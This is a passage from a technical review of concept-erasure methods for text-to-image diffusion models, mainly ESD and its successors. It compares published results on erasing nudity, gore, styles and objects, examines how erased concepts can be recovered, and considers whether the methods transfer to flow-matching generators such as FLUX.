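Here $c'$ is a token vector, adjusted during training so that the frozen model's prediction for it stays close to both the frozen model's and the student's predictions for the erased word. Li and colleagues intend $c'$ to sit near the centre of a family of related words, because erasing "nudity" alone had barely changed the predictions for "sexual" and "erotic". The learned vector is meant to make erasure more complete, while the weight penalty is meant to preserve the rest of what the model can generate.

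In the nudity test, AEGIS had a COCO FID of 17.43, compared with 18.18 for ESD and 16.7 for the unedited model, so by this measure it caused about half as much damage as ESD. Its CLIP score was 0.303, barely better than ESD's 0.302 and below the original's 0.311. Distance in weights is also only a proxy for what users care about, since a small change to one weight may spoil many pictures and a large change to another may spoil none.

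### Adding somewhere to go

ESD pushes the model away from a concept without specifying what should replace it. Chen, Wang and Li (2025) argue in *Bi-Erasing* that pushing harder and harder takes the denoising path out of the region of natural images and leaves hollow, washed-out areas where the concept used to be. Their method combines ESD's push with a pull towards an acceptable substitute.

Unlike ESD, the method needs pictures. Chen and colleagues used 200 training images, some showing the unwanted concept and others a safe alternative. A segmentation model blanks out the background, and an image encoder turns each picture into vectors that enter the U-Net through extra cross-attention branches. If $n$ and $p$ are the frozen model's predictions given a negative and a positive image, the two training targets are

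$$u - \eta\,(n - u) \qquad \text{and} \qquad p + \omega\,(p - u)$$

The left term is ESD's target, conditioned on an image instead of a word. The right term is ordinary guidance towards the substitute, with $\omega$ now setting its strength. Training first emphasises the left term, which pushes the model away from the erased concept, then gradually strengthens the right term, which pulls it towards the substitute.

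A preliminary experiment on Stable Diffusion 1.5 compared the two directions. Attack success rate (ASR) here means the share of nude images, although prompts such as "naked person" are not attacks.

| Training | ASR | FID |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 0.91 | 14.75 |
| Push only | 0.48 | 15.87 |
| Pull only | 0.86 | 16.24 |
| Both | 0.57 | 15.48 |

Adding the pull improved FID by 0.39 and let more nudity through. Even that modest gain is uncertain, because a later table in the paper lists text-only training with the same ASR of 0.48 and the same CLIP score, but an FID of 18.18 instead of 15.87. Chen and colleagues don't explain the difference, which is about six times the gain.

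The full method, which combines the word, both kinds of picture and the masks, erased more than ESD. On the I2P prompts, NudeNet found 80 exposed body parts, compared with 130 for ESD and 507 for the unedited model. But its COCO FID was slightly worse than ESD's (18.46 against 18.18), and its CLIP score was only slightly better (0.304 against 0.302). So in the main comparison the positive direction did not reduce the damage to ordinary images, though it may have allowed stronger erasure at the same level of damage. Training on pictures without the word left the ASR at 0.90, so the text remains essential. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that finding suitable positive examples is an open problem.

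### Should every concept have its own target?

*Fantastic Targets* criticises most methods, including ESD, for mapping every unwanted concept to the same target, such as an empty prompt or "a photo". If erasing each concept puts different neighbouring concepts at risk, a single target must be a poor choice for some unwanted concepts.

Taken literally, the criticism doesn't apply to ESD, because ESD's target contains the concept direction, so the target for a church differs from the target for a French horn. The paper's experiments also don't test negative guidance directly, because all seven kinds of target they compare are predictions for some prompt.

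The same criticism still applies to ESD, whose target depends on the erased concept but doesn't account for related ones. ESD's target is also further from the model's original prediction for the concept than an empty-prompt target is, in the same direction. If the empty-prompt target is already too far away to spare related concepts, ESD's is unlikely to damage them less. This is an inference from the two losses, and adding a negatively guided target to the seven in the comparison would test it directly.

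Adaptive Guided Erasure (AGE), the paper's own method, searches during training for a target mixture of words. The model's prediction for the mixture should differ clearly from its prediction for the erased concept, and should be the one the current edit is disturbing most. The first criterion rules out synonyms, and the second favours closely related concepts. The student then learns to give the mixture's prediction when prompted with the erased concept, and to leave its prediction for the mixture itself unchanged. For "nudity", the search passed through words such as "model", "drawing" and "toy".

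ESD appears in the paper as a baseline. In one test, each method erased five Imagenette classes at once and had to keep the other five, with these averages over four such splits:

| Method | Erased classes no longer recognised | Kept classes recognised (top guess) | Kept classes recognised (top five) | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 22.0% | 78.0% | 97.6% | 16.1 |
| ESD | 95.5% | 41.2% | 56.1% | 17.9 |
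| *Ablating Concepts* | 98.4% | 44.2% | 66.5% | 16.6 |
| AGE | 98.1% | 73.6% | 95.6% | 16.1 |

ESD lost 37 points on the remaining classes when five were erased, far more than the 15 it lost when one was erased in the original test. AGE lost only 4. Unlike ESD, AGE uses both a nearby target and a term that protects the concept most at risk, and the table doesn't show how much each contributes. *Ablating Concepts*, which trains towards the prediction for another prompt, preserved only slightly more than ESD by the stricter measure, so having a target is evidently not enough.

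### How far to trust the gains

*All but One*, CRCE, Bi-Erasing, AEGIS and AGE beat ESD in comparisons run by the groups that proposed them. Those groups chose the tests and tuned their own methods, but usually ran ESD with its standard settings. The evidence that ESD harms other concepts is firmer, because Gandikota and colleagues found this harm themselves and several rival groups have since found it using different concepts and judges.

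*Bi-Erasing* and *AEGIS* report identical FID and CLIP scores for ESD, and their figures for four other methods also match. Both papers probably took these figures from one earlier measurement, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. However, they compare the figures with different unedited models. *Bi-Erasing* gives a baseline FID of 14.75 for Stable Diffusion 1.5, while *AEGIS* gives 16.7 for version 1.4. The same ESD result therefore looks like a loss of 3.4 points in *Bi-Erasing* and 1.5 in *AEGIS*.

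AGE, at least, has been tested by a competitor. In Li and colleagues' table, its FID after erasing nudity was 16.79, almost equal to the unedited model's and clearly better than ESD's. *Fantastic Targets* had reported a larger advantage over ESD, 14.20 against 17.14. Li and colleagues' results therefore support the claim that AGE does less damage to ordinary images, but AGE also produced nudity more often than ESD when the prompts were designed to bring it back.

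## Is the concept gone, or only avoided?

An ESD model often draws the erased concept again when it receives a cue other than the concept's name. This contradicts Gandikota and colleagues, who state in their abstract that ESD "cannot be circumvented even if a user has access to model weights" and conclude that an edited model is safe to distribute. The evidence comes from later work, including a paper that two of ESD's inventors co-wrote.

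An edited model has no separate filter to delete, but its weights may still contain the concept. The ESD paper tests only ordinary prompts, so it offers little evidence that the concept is gone. Its introduction claims only that users cannot "easily" circumvent the edit, which is a weaker claim than the one in its abstract.

### Two ways to stop drawing something

*When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* (Lu, Kriplani et al., 2025) starts from the fact that a diffusion model produces a coherent picture even when the prompt is a random string of letters. So if an edited model produces a landscape for the prompt "dog", we can't tell from the picture alone whether the model has lost the ability to draw dogs or is responding to the word as it would to a random string.

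Lu and colleagues propose two models of what an edit might do. In guidance-based avoidance, the edit changes where the prompt steers the sampler. The model can still draw dogs, but the word "dog" no longer leads to them. In destruction-based removal, the edit makes pictures of dogs unlikely whatever the prompt. The published version (NeurIPS 2025) defines removal more precisely, as lowering the concept's unconditional likelihood.

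In the notation of ESD's derivation, avoidance changes $P(x \mid c)$ but leaves $P(x)$ mostly unchanged, while removal lowers $P(x)$ for images that show the concept. The derivation has removal as its goal, but the loss trains the model only for avoidance, so any removal has to be a side effect of changing weights that all prompts share.

SDD, which Lu and colleagues did not test, aims at avoidance from the start.

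Gradient ascent is the simplest way to try to remove a concept. It trains the network to increase the ordinary diffusion loss on pictures of the concept, so the network gets worse at denoising such pictures. Unlike ESD, it needs images. Lu and colleagues generated 500 per concept with the original model.

### How much comes back

Lu and colleagues erased 13 concepts from Stable Diffusion 1.4, each in a separate run. Three were the styles of Van Gogh, Picasso and Andy Warhol, and the other ten were objects, nine of them from the Imagenette test in the ESD paper.

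The comparison covered seven methods: ESD-x, ESD-u, gradient ascent, Task Vector, STEREO, UCE and RECE. Task Vector trains a copy of the model to draw the concept more, then moves the original weights in the opposite direction. STEREO searches for inputs that bring the concept back and trains the model against them. UCE and RECE calculate new cross-attention weights from a formula.

The table gives the share of images in which a classifier recognised the erased concept, first when the model received the concept's name and then when it received other cues. Lower is better except in the last row, which shows how often the classifier recognised concepts that were meant to stay. The figures are from the preprint.

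| Cue | Unedited | ESD-x | ESD-u | Task Vector | STEREO | Gradient ascent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The concept's name | – | 3.6% | 1.0% | 2.2% | 0.0% | 0.6% |
| A learned substitute for the name | – | 65.9% | 31.8% | 6.2% | 6.3% | 0.6% |
| An alternative text prompt | – | 21.0% | 16.6% | 10.3% | 3.7% | 6.5% |
| A picture with its centre missing | 77.7% | 69.1% | 68.5% | 66.8% | 63.8% | 61.7% |
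| The original model's image, early stage | 78.0% | 37.8% | 32.5% | 2.4% | 3.2% | 1.1% |
| The original model's image, later stage | 78.0% | 54.8% | 36.9% | 6.1% | 21.2% | 3.2% |
| The name, with altered sampling | – | 30.7% | 27.7% | 11.0% | 1.1% | 2.7% |
| Unrelated concepts | – | 71.3% | 70.4% | 60.4% | 52.8% | 52.2% |

Both ESD variants appear to erase a concept almost perfectly when the prompt uses its name. But when a learned substitute replaced the name, the concept returned in 66% of ESD-x's images and 32% of ESD-u's. *Erased or Dormant?* (2025) and *Memories of Forgotten Concepts* (Rusanovsky, 2025) also report that erased concepts often remain recoverable.

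ESD-x had the higher rate on every test, as expected, since it edits only the layers that take the prompt as input. In the two rows with unfinished images, ESD-x's rate rose from 38% to 55% when the original model had completed more of the image, while ESD-u's rose only from 33% to 37%. So ESD-u seems to resist the concept somewhat even when the concept is already forming in the image. Its remaining failures may come partly from ESD's training inputs, which show the concept less and less as the student learns to avoid it.

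These tests are not equally informative. In the test with incomplete pictures, the classifier judged the whole image, including the part given to the model, which helps explain why even gradient ascent scored 62%. Lu and colleagues also measured the CLIP similarity between the filled-in area and the concept, which was 29.5 for the unedited model, 24.8 for gradient ascent and 23.9 for ESD-u. By this measure, ESD-u erased slightly more than gradient ascent did, so the test does not justify putting the two methods in different categories.

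For the altered-sampling figures, Lu and colleagues generated 24 images per prompt and kept the one closest to the concept. If each image independently had a 1.5% chance of showing the concept, at least one of the 24 would show it about 30% of the time. The row therefore shows that prompts naming the concept can still produce it, but not that 30% of single images contain it.

The learned substitutes probably draw on information the model still has. Because the search works from pictures of the concept, it could have supplied information the model had lost, but then it should also have worked on gradient ascent, where it succeeded only 0.6% of the time. General damage to the gradient ascent model can't explain much of this gap, since the classifier still recognised 52% of its images of other concepts.

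Still, 52% is low when both ESD variants keep about 70%. STEREO kept nearly as little, and Task Vector fell in between on both measures. The reported margins are below three percentage points, so the differences are unlikely to be noise, but they do depend on when training stops. Gradient ascent can ruin a whole model if it runs too long, and Lu and colleagues limited it to 60 steps for most concepts and 10 for English springers and garbage trucks.

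*Where Do Erased Concepts Go in Diffusion Models?*, an earlier, shorter version of the study by Lu, Kriplani and colleagues, gives average CLIP scores on unrelated concepts of 29.4 for ESD-u and 30.7 for Task Vector. The later preprint swaps the two scores. The later order is more plausible because it agrees with the classifier, but the change is a reason not to rely on small differences between these methods.

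The published version adds a classifier-guided test of whether the edited models still encode the erased concept. On their project page, Lu and colleagues conclude that models edited with UCE, ESD-x or ESD-u "still encode the concept but weakly guide away from it". They tested objects and painting styles but not nudity, the concept people most often want erased, and they say that abstract ideas such as violence are outside the study's scope.

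### What the model draws instead

If a model has lost a concept, prompting it with the concept's name should produce pictures of something similar. The prompt still steers the sampler towards the concept, but pictures of the concept are no longer likely, so the sampler ends up at the closest thing that is still likely. If the model only avoids the concept, the name doesn't steer the sampler towards anything in particular, and the pictures should vary.

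To test this, Lu and colleagues prompted each model with the concept's name at successive stages of the edit. At each stage, they generated 25 images per concept, averaged their CLIP embeddings and measured the distance from the original model's images of the concept. With gradient ascent and Task Vector, the distance grew roughly linearly, and the images converged on one substitute, which they call a "memory sink". They found that the original model could already generate this substitute. With ESD-x and ESD-u, the distance rose at first and then levelled off, and the images were varied. They interpret this as the concept's name leading to unconditional generation.

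The CLIP scores in the name test fit this account. The classifier almost never recognised the erased concept in either method's images, but gradient ascent's images had a similarity of 24.3 to the concept, compared with 20.9 for ESD-u. A substitute close to the concept would produce this pattern.

The result for ESD is nevertheless surprising. SDD aims for unconditional generation, and ESD's target is even further from the concept. For an ideal ESD student, guidance multiplies the push away from the concept to $-\alpha\eta$, which should make the images far from ordinary. In *Set You Straight*, Li and colleagues similarly warn that erasure without a replacement concept can disrupt the sampling path and leave visible artefacts. The variety is also unexpected, because strong constant guidance crowded the samples into a few places in Takagi and Sugiyama's experiment with artificial clusters.

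The simplest explanation is that the student fits its target imperfectly, because guidance magnifies any shortfall. With $\eta = 1$ and a guidance scale of 7.5, a student that has moved 60% of the way to its target has a coefficient of only $-1.5$ on the concept direction, whereas a perfect student has $-7.5$.

Lu and colleagues also trained ESD for only 200 steps at a learning rate of $2 \times 10^{-5}$, whereas the ESD paper used 1,000 steps at $10^{-5}$. Adam typically changes a weight by no more than about the learning rate at each step, so the shorter run could move the weights only about 40% as far. A longer run might therefore have made the concepts harder to recover. We can't check this with the name test, because a student can pass it after getting only about halfway to its target. The short ESD-u runs even did better on that test than the ESD paper's longer ones. The classifier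 recognised the concept in 1.0% of images from the short runs and 12.6% from the longer ones, though the classifiers and the sets of concepts differed.

A poor fit doesn't explain why the outputs would stay near unconditional generation as training continues. A shift in the unconditional prediction could. If it moves away from the concept along with the conditional prediction, guidance has only a small difference to multiply. Write $u$ for the original unconditional prediction and $d$ for the concept direction, and take a student that has covered 70% of the distance to its target, so that its prediction for the concept is $u - 0.4\,d$. With an unchanged unconditional prediction, guidance turns this into $u - 3\,d$. If the unconditional prediction has drifted to $u - 0.3\,d$, the result is

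$$u - 0.3\,d + 7.5\,(-0.4\,d + 0.3\,d) = u - 1.05\,d$$

Such a drift would make the two categories harder to tell apart. ESD's derivation gives an unconditional prediction of $u - 0.3\,d$ at $\eta = 0.3$, so the model would have become less likely to draw the concept whatever the prompt. That is a mild form of removal by Lu and colleagues' definition. ESD-u is more likely than the other variant to drift this way, since it trains layers that act on the image regardless of the prompt, and the concepts it erased were also harder to bring back.

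The way Lu and colleagues measured distance may explain the rest. They plot distance from the original concept, not from unconditional images. Once a set of pictures no longer shows a golf ball, pushing it further away may barely change that distance, so the curve could level off even if the pictures kept changing. On the project page for the published version, they describe ESD's transitions as abrupt and its outputs as diverse, but don't describe the outputs as close to unconditional generation. The choice of measurement explains only the levelling off, though, because a strong push should still have made the images less varied. A student that fits its target imperfectly, combined with some drift in the unconditional prediction, explains both observations and is probably most of the answer.

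### When avoidance is enough

Under Kim and Qi's definition, a concept is erased if prompts containing it produce no typical image of it. By that standard, ESD-u's 1.0% is close to success, and that is enough for some uses. If a company runs the model on its own computers and accepts only text, its users have no access to the weights, the sampler or unfinished images, so they cannot use most of the cues in the table. Avoidance also harms the model's other outputs less than gradient ascent does, so such a company would have little reason to choose gradient ascent.

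Many image services don't meet the condition that users can send only text. They let people upload a picture and change part of it, which supplies a visual cue. Ordinary text also brought the concept back in 17% to 21% of ESD's images, as one row of the table shows. Finding that text required access to the edited model, but anyone could then type it into a service that runs the same weights.

Open release, the main reason Gandikota and colleagues gave for editing weights, is harder to defend. In an open release, ESD still protects people who don't want to see nudity and might otherwise get it from an innocent prompt. But it doesn't stop someone determined to get the concept back, so the claim that the edited weights are safe to distribute doesn't hold. The more thorough methods also failed some tests. STEREO never generated the concept when prompted by name, but it completed 21% of the original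 model's later-stage images recognisably.

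## Does the method carry over to newer image generators?

ESD's arithmetic transfers exactly to flow-matching generators, but so far the method has been less effective at removing nudity from their output. On Stable Diffusion 1.4, ESD-u reduced the number of images with exposed body parts generated from I2P prompts by 83%. On FLUX, the reported reductions range from 13% to 43%. The flow-matching models tested, FLUX.1 and Stable Diffusion 3.5, both date from 2024, so these results may not hold for the generators of late 2026.

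Designers changed several things after Stable Diffusion 1.4, and each change affects something that ESD relied on:

| Change | What ESD relied on |
|---|---|
| Velocities instead of noise predictions | a noise prediction for each prompt |
| Transformers that process text and image together | separate cross-attention layers |
| Guidance distilled into the weights | a usable unconditional prediction, and a sampler that amplifies the edit |
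| Very few sampling steps | predictions that are averages over clean images |
| Images built from discrete tokens | a noisy image and its score |

### Velocities in place of noise

ESD can be used on flow-matching models. Grebe and colleagues write its target in velocities, which a few lines of algebra show is valid, and run it on both FLUX and Stable Diffusion 3.5. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Closed-Form Concept Erasure via Double Projections*, left ESD out of their FLUX tests because it works on predicted noise, while flow-matching models predict a vector field. Kumar and colleagues also considered ESD incompatible with Stable Diffusion 3.

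FLUX and Stable Diffusion 3.5 use rectified flow, in which a noisy image is a straight-line mixture of a clean image and noise, with $t$ between 0 and 1:

$$x_t = (1-t)\,x_0 + t\,\epsilon$$

The network learns to predict the velocity $\epsilon - x_0$. Solving the mixture for $x_0$ and substituting gives

$$\epsilon - x_0 = \frac{\epsilon - x_t}{1-t}$$

The network already receives $x_t$ and $t$, so the noise is the only unknown on the right. An ideal velocity prediction is therefore a rescaled and shifted noise prediction:

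$$v(x_t, c, t) = \frac{\epsilon(x_t, c, t) - x_t}{1-t}$$

The same relation holds for the empty prompt. When we subtract one velocity from the other to get the concept direction, $x_t$ cancels, and ESD's target becomes

$$v(x_t, t) - \eta\left[v(x_t, c, t) - v(x_t, t)\right] = \frac{\epsilon_{\text{target}}(x_t, c, t) - x_t}{1-t}$$

The left side is the target Grebe and colleagues use, and the right side is the original ESD target converted to a velocity. The two sides are equal for every $\eta$.

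The earlier two-number example confirms this. The noise predictions were $(0.2, 0.5)$ without the concept and $(0.8, 0.1)$ with it, and the target at $\eta = 1$ was $(-0.4, 0.9)$. At $t = 0.5$ and $x_t = (1, 1)$, the corresponding velocities are $(-1.6, -1.0)$ and $(-0.4, -1.8)$, and negative guidance gives a target velocity of $(-2.8, -0.2)$. Converting the earlier noise target to a velocity gives the same result.

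Training on velocities puts more emphasis than the original loss on the early, noisy steps that fix the layout, because a squared error between velocities equals the squared error between noise predictions divided by $(1-t)^2$. The same error in the noise prediction therefore counts 100 times as much at $t = 0.9$ as it would in the original loss, but only 1.2 times as much at $t = 0.1$. Multiplying the velocity loss by $(1-t)^2$ restores the original emphasis.

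The claim of incompatibility is therefore true only of the original software, which looks for layers of Stable Diffusion's U-Net. Zhang and colleagues, a different group, write in *Differential Vector Erasure* (DVE) that earlier methods do not readily transfer to flow matching, and *FlowErase-RL* (2026) describes them as ineffective on FLUX. Both papers are inconsistent, because they also report results for ESD on FLUX.

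SDD should transfer even more easily, since its target is a single velocity for the empty prompt, with no subtraction. None of these papers includes SDD in its comparisons.

### A network without cross-attention layers

FLUX and Stable Diffusion 3.5 replace the U-Net with a diffusion transformer, which cuts the latent into patches and treats each patch as a token. In FLUX's dual blocks, image and text tokens have separate weight matrices but share one attention operation, so every token can attend to every other. No layer is used only to bring in the prompt, so ESD-x and ESD-u have no exact counterparts.

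For ESD, Grebe and colleagues train a rank-16 LoRA adapter on only the query and key matrices in the dual blocks, for both kinds of token. The adapter has about 7.5 million parameters, equal to 0.06% of FLUX's 12 billion. They use the training settings described earlier.

Training only the query and key weights can make the model attend less to the word "nudity", but it can't change what that word contributes when the model does attend to it. This could make the edit weaker on prompts where no single word leads to nudity.

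The choice of layers comes from EraseAnything, a 2025 method by Daiheng Gao and colleagues and one of the first designed for these models. As Grebe and colleagues describe it, EraseAnything solves two nested optimisation problems. The inner one uses a loss based on ESD, with an extra term that reduces attention to the concept's keyword. It also randomly shuffles the prompt's tokens so that the edit doesn't overfit to their order. The outer one protects unrelated concepts, partly with a contrastive loss that relies on a language model. EraseAnything's code also includes versions of ESD and other older methods for FLUX.

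### Guidance built into the weights

FLUX avoids the cost of two predictions per sampling step through guidance distillation, which trains a network to output the guided prediction in a single call. In FLUX.1 dev, the open model in most of these tests, the guidance scale $g$ is an extra input. If $u$ is the ordinary unconditional velocity and $d$ the concept direction, an ideal distilled network gives

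$$V(c, g) = u + g\,d, \qquad V(\varnothing, g) = u$$

where $\varnothing$ is the empty prompt. Using these outputs in ESD's target gives

$$V(\varnothing, g) - \eta\left[V(c, g) - V(\varnothing, g)\right] = u - \eta g\, d$$

The guidance scale now multiplies the erasure strength inside the training target. At $g = 3.5$, the value DVE uses for FLUX, and $\eta = 1$, the student starts at $u + 3.5\,d$ and has to reach $u - 3.5\,d$, a distance of $7d$. On Stable Diffusion 1.4 it only has to move by $2d$, because the user's sampler then multiplies the result by 7.5. On FLUX the weights have to produce the whole change, so the same number of training steps may complete a smaller part of the edit.

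The calculation also assumes that the empty prompt still gives $u$. Ordinary use of a distilled network never requires this, so the distillation may not have preserved it. If the network's output for an empty prompt is not an average over all images, the bracket no longer isolates the concept. A mismatch in $g$ is another risk, because a student trained at one guidance scale has to generalise to the scale a user selects, whereas an ordinary sampler applies the scale outside the network.

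Distilled guidance has one advantage for ESD. A sampler that makes a single call to a distilled network doesn't use the unconditional prediction, so drift in that prediction can't affect other prompts through guidance.

All of this is derived for an ideal network, and the published comparisons don't isolate any of these effects. Grebe and colleagues don't specify whether they fed their sampling scale of 3 into FLUX's guidance input or used it to combine two separate predictions. One of their results does fit the explanation. Erasing Stitch from FLUX took 200 steps at a learning rate of $10^{-3}$, while Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, which uses ordinary guidance, needed only 100 steps at a tenth of that rate, and recognition fell from 100% to 6%. But that model is about a fifth of FLUX's size, which could also explain the difference.

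### How much does ESD remove from FLUX?

Every ESD score on FLUX comes from researchers who were proposing a competing method. They had more reason to tune their own method than to tune ESD, although Grebe and colleagues did adjust ESD's training length for each kind of concept. For nudity, all four papers use NudeNet:

| Reported by | Generator and test | Unedited | ESD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grebe and colleagues | FLUX.1 dev, 931 I2P prompts on nudity, unsafe images | 20.2% | 17.6% |
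| | the same, Ring-A-Bell prompts | 63.9% | 62.1% |
| | the same, MMA-Diffusion prompts | 27.4% | 14.0% |
| Zhang and colleagues (DVE) | FLUX.1 dev, I2P, unsafe images | 8.1% | 4.6% |
| | the same, I2P, exposed body parts | 605 | 506 |
| *FlowErase-RL* | FLUX.1 Schnell, I2P, exposed body parts | 602 | 419 |
| *FlowErase-OPD* | the same, twelve concepts erased at once | 602 | 482 |

Ring-A-Bell and MMA-Diffusion are sets of prompts that other researchers designed to bypass safety measures. The DVE paper takes its figure of 506 from EraseAnything but doesn't attribute its image percentages to that source. This probably explains why ESD seems to remove 43% of the nudity by one count and only 16% by the other.

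*FlowErase-RL* also reports an "attack success rate" of 69.6% for ESD on I2P. This is 419 divided by 602, so ESD removed about 30% of the exposed body parts; it doesn't mean that 70% of images showed nudity. The DVE paper uses the same term for the share of images with nudity, and reports 4.6% for ESD. *FlowErase-OPD*, which shares authors with *FlowErase-RL*, repeats that paper's results for ESD erasing nudity alone, so the two papers provide only one measurement.

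ESD's 1.8-point improvement on the Ring-A-Bell prompts could be due to chance. When Grebe and colleagues repeated another method, EraseFlow, its scores on those prompts varied by about 3.7 points from run to run.

ESD does far better when the prompt names a sharply defined target. Grebe and colleagues generated 100 images for each target and used Gemini 2.5 Flash, a multimodal model, to judge whether the person or character appeared. Angela Merkel appeared in none of the images, and Son Goku, a cartoon hero, appeared in only two. Recognition of three other public figures fell to 68%, and recognition of three other characters fell to 71%. For "bloody gore", ESD reduced disturbing images from 100 to 4 when the prompts used that exact phrase, a far larger drop than on risky prompts that described such scenes in other words.

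The failure on nudity may be partly due to wording, since the training word was "nudity" but the simple test prompts asked for a "naked person". Adding "naked" to the training phrase helped only modestly on these prompts, so wording can't be the whole explanation.

The DVE paper's test on artists' styles provides almost no evidence either way. A classifier never ranked Van Gogh, Leonardo da Vinci or Picasso as the most likely artist, even for images from unedited FLUX, so there was very little recognisable style to remove. Picasso appeared among the top five guesses for 42% of the original images and 44% of those made after ESD.

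### Where does the edit get lost?

The concept direction itself seems to work on FLUX. In the DVE paper, a negative prompt, which subtracts that direction during sampling, reduced the number of exposed body parts from 605 to 163, far below the 506 reported for ESD. ESD's problem is therefore probably in training the edit into the weights. The 163 and 506 figures come from different groups, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

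The trainable layers can't be the main obstacle. Grebe and colleagues' own method, GEM, trains the same query and key matrices at the same learning rate, yet it left nudity in only 6.8% of images on the I2P prompts and in 10 of the 100 images from simple prompts. GEM differs from ESD in its pull towards "fully dressed", its restriction to early steps, and its training on ten noisy images from each sampling run instead of one, and the comparison doesn't show which difference matters most.

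Kumari's *Ablating Concepts* allows a closer comparison of the training targets. Grebe and colleagues ran it with the same layers and settings as ESD, but trained the model to match the frozen model's prediction for a safe prompt. The training images also came from the safe prompt instead of the unwanted concept.

| Erased | Test | Unedited | ESD | *Ablating Concepts* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nudity | I2P | 20.2% | 17.6% | 12.4% |
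| | Risky prompts | 51.6% | 46.9% | 32.8% |
| | MMA-Diffusion | 27.4% | 14.0% | 19.3% |
| | Simple prompts | 77% | 56% | 53% |
| | Shift in ordinary images (FID) | 0 | 4.1 | 8.1 |
| Gore | Risky prompts | 83.9% | 73.7% | 79.0% |
| | Simple prompts | 100% | 4% | 66% |
| | Shift in ordinary images (FID) | 0 | 5.0 | 6.0 |

Neither target is better in every case. "Fully dressed" is an obvious substitute for nudity, and aiming for it removed more nudity than ESD did on most of the prompt sets, although it changed ordinary images about twice as much. For gore, the substitute was "safe and clean", which is a vague description of an image, and ESD did better on every measure. This suggests that negative guidance is most useful on newer models when there is no good replacement concept. Not needing a replacement was also one of the method's original attractions.

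EraseAnything's additions to ESD don't appear to solve the problem. EraseAnything reported 199 exposed body parts on I2P, compared with 506 for ESD, but the advantage on I2P disappeared when other groups tested both methods. The DVE paper found nudity in 4.7% of images from EraseAnything and 4.6% from ESD, and Grebe and colleagues found 17.7% and 17.6%. EraseAnything kept a modest lead on several sets of prompts designed to get around safety measures. *FlowErase-RL* found a somewhat larger advantage for EraseAnything on another version of FLUX, with 360 exposed body parts against 419 for ESD.

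ESD was also slower than GEM at erasing nudity from FLUX, taking 32 minutes on an A100 graphics card compared with GEM's three and a half.

### Methods that give up the fixed push

DVE returns to changing the sampler instead of the weights. At each step, it computes the velocity for a safe concept minus the velocity for the unwanted one, written $\Delta v$. To make this direction easier to follow, DVE first reverses the sign of the velocities, so that they point from noise to image. It then measures how far the user's velocity goes along $\Delta v$:

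$$s = \frac{v_{\text{user}} \cdot \Delta v}{\lVert \Delta v \rVert}$$

A negative $s$ means that the picture is moving towards the unwanted concept. DVE intervenes only when $s$ falls below a threshold $\tau$, by adding $\gamma(\tau - s)$ in the safe direction. With the standard settings of $\gamma = 3$ and $\tau = -15$, a velocity with $s = -10$ doesn't change, while one with $s = -40$ gets a correction of 75 and ends up at $s = +35$.

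Like DNG, this method adjusts the strength of guidance to the image, and it addresses the same problem. Without the threshold rule and with $\gamma = 2$, the program left 22 exposed body parts, but COCO FID rose from 21.3 to 41.5. With the standard settings, it left 146 at an FID of 21.7. Generating an image took three times as long as with unedited FLUX. Users can remove the correction as easily as they can remove a negative prompt.

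*FlowErase-RL* changes the weights without needing a concept direction. It generates a group of images for the same prompt and scores each one with a nudity detector and with CLIP, which measures how well the image matches a version of the prompt without nudity. Training makes images that scored above the group's average more likely. A separate reward on unrelated prompts protects the rest of the model. This approach suits a guidance-distilled model because it doesn't require an unconditional prediction.

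On FLUX.1 Schnell, *FlowErase-RL* reduced NudeNet's count of exposed body parts from 602 to 53. Training used a different detector, so the model can't have achieved this merely by learning to produce nudity that NudeNet misses. But on Stable Diffusion 1.4, the same approach worsened COCO FID from 34.9 to 56.4, so its good image quality on FLUX may depend on the larger model.

*FlowErase-OPD* combines several such edits in one student. As in ESD, the student learns from a teacher's predictions on noisy images that the student generated, but here each concept has its own teacher, a model already trained with *FlowErase-RL*. With twelve concepts in one student, it left 66 exposed body parts, compared with 482 for ESD. However, it requires twelve reinforcement-learning runs before the final training, whereas ESD needs only the names of the twelve concepts.

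### Models that need only a few steps

The two FlowErase papers use FLUX.1 Schnell, a version built to generate images in very few steps. They sample it in 12 steps at a guidance scale of 1, so guidance does not amplify the prompt's effect during sampling.

ESD's theory is also weaker for few-step models. Tweedie's formula connects a prediction to the score only if the prediction is an average over the possible clean images. Such an average would leave the picture blurry after one or two steps, so developers train few-step models to produce a plausible sharp image instead. We can still subtract one prediction from another, but the difference isn't necessarily the gradient of any log-probability. ESD may still work on these models, but we would need experiments to show that, because the derivation no longer supports it.

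ESD performs poorly at erasing objects on Schnell. In *FlowErase-RL*, the classifier's accuracy after ESD fell to 54.8% of its original value on the erased objects and 55.4% on the objects that were supposed to stay, so the edit damaged both almost equally. On FLUX.1 dev, by contrast, the DVE paper found that ESD lowered accuracy on erased objects from 88.3% to 26.3%, while accuracy on other objects remained at 83.3%.

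DVE's results changed in a similar way. Accuracy on the remaining objects was 86.3% on FLUX.1 dev, close to the unedited model's, but *FlowErase-RL* reports that only 19.4% of the original accuracy survived on Schnell. The two papers share several authors, so unfamiliarity with DVE probably didn't cause the drop. More likely, the difference between two predictions isolates a concept less well in Schnell, or the settings chosen for FLUX.1 dev don't suit Schnell. Testing both methods on Schnell at several strengths would help distinguish these explanations.

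### Generators that build images from tokens

Autoregressive generators have neither noise predictions nor velocities, so in *OBLIVIATE*, Shakibania and colleagues apply ESD's subtraction to the scores for the next token.

The formula has a simpler meaning here than in a diffusion model. Let $p(k)$ be the probability of token $k$ without the concept in the prompt, and $p(k \mid c)$ its probability with the concept. Scores are logarithms of probabilities up to a constant, so negative guidance gives

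$$p_{\text{target}}(k) \propto \frac{p(k)^{1+\eta}}{p(k \mid c)^{\eta}} \propto \frac{p(k)}{P(c \mid k)^{\eta}}$$

This is the density from ESD's derivation, applied to one token. Suppose three tokens have probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 without the concept and 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 with it. At $\eta = 1$, the target probabilities are about 0.19, 0.56 and 0.25. The first token, which is the most typical of the concept, becomes much less likely. The second gains the most because the concept reduces its probability by the largest factor.

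The match is exact only for each token given the ones before it. The program renormalises the probabilities at every position, so the finished images don't follow ESD's stated density. Tilting at every noise level similarly fails to produce that density in diffusion models.

The transfer worked well in practice. Even at $\eta = 1$, nudity fell to 11% of images or less on all three generators in the earlier comparison of strengths. Grebe also co-wrote *OBLIVIATE*, so the weak ESD results on FLUX more likely reflect something about FLUX or the training settings used there than a general failure to implement negative guidance.

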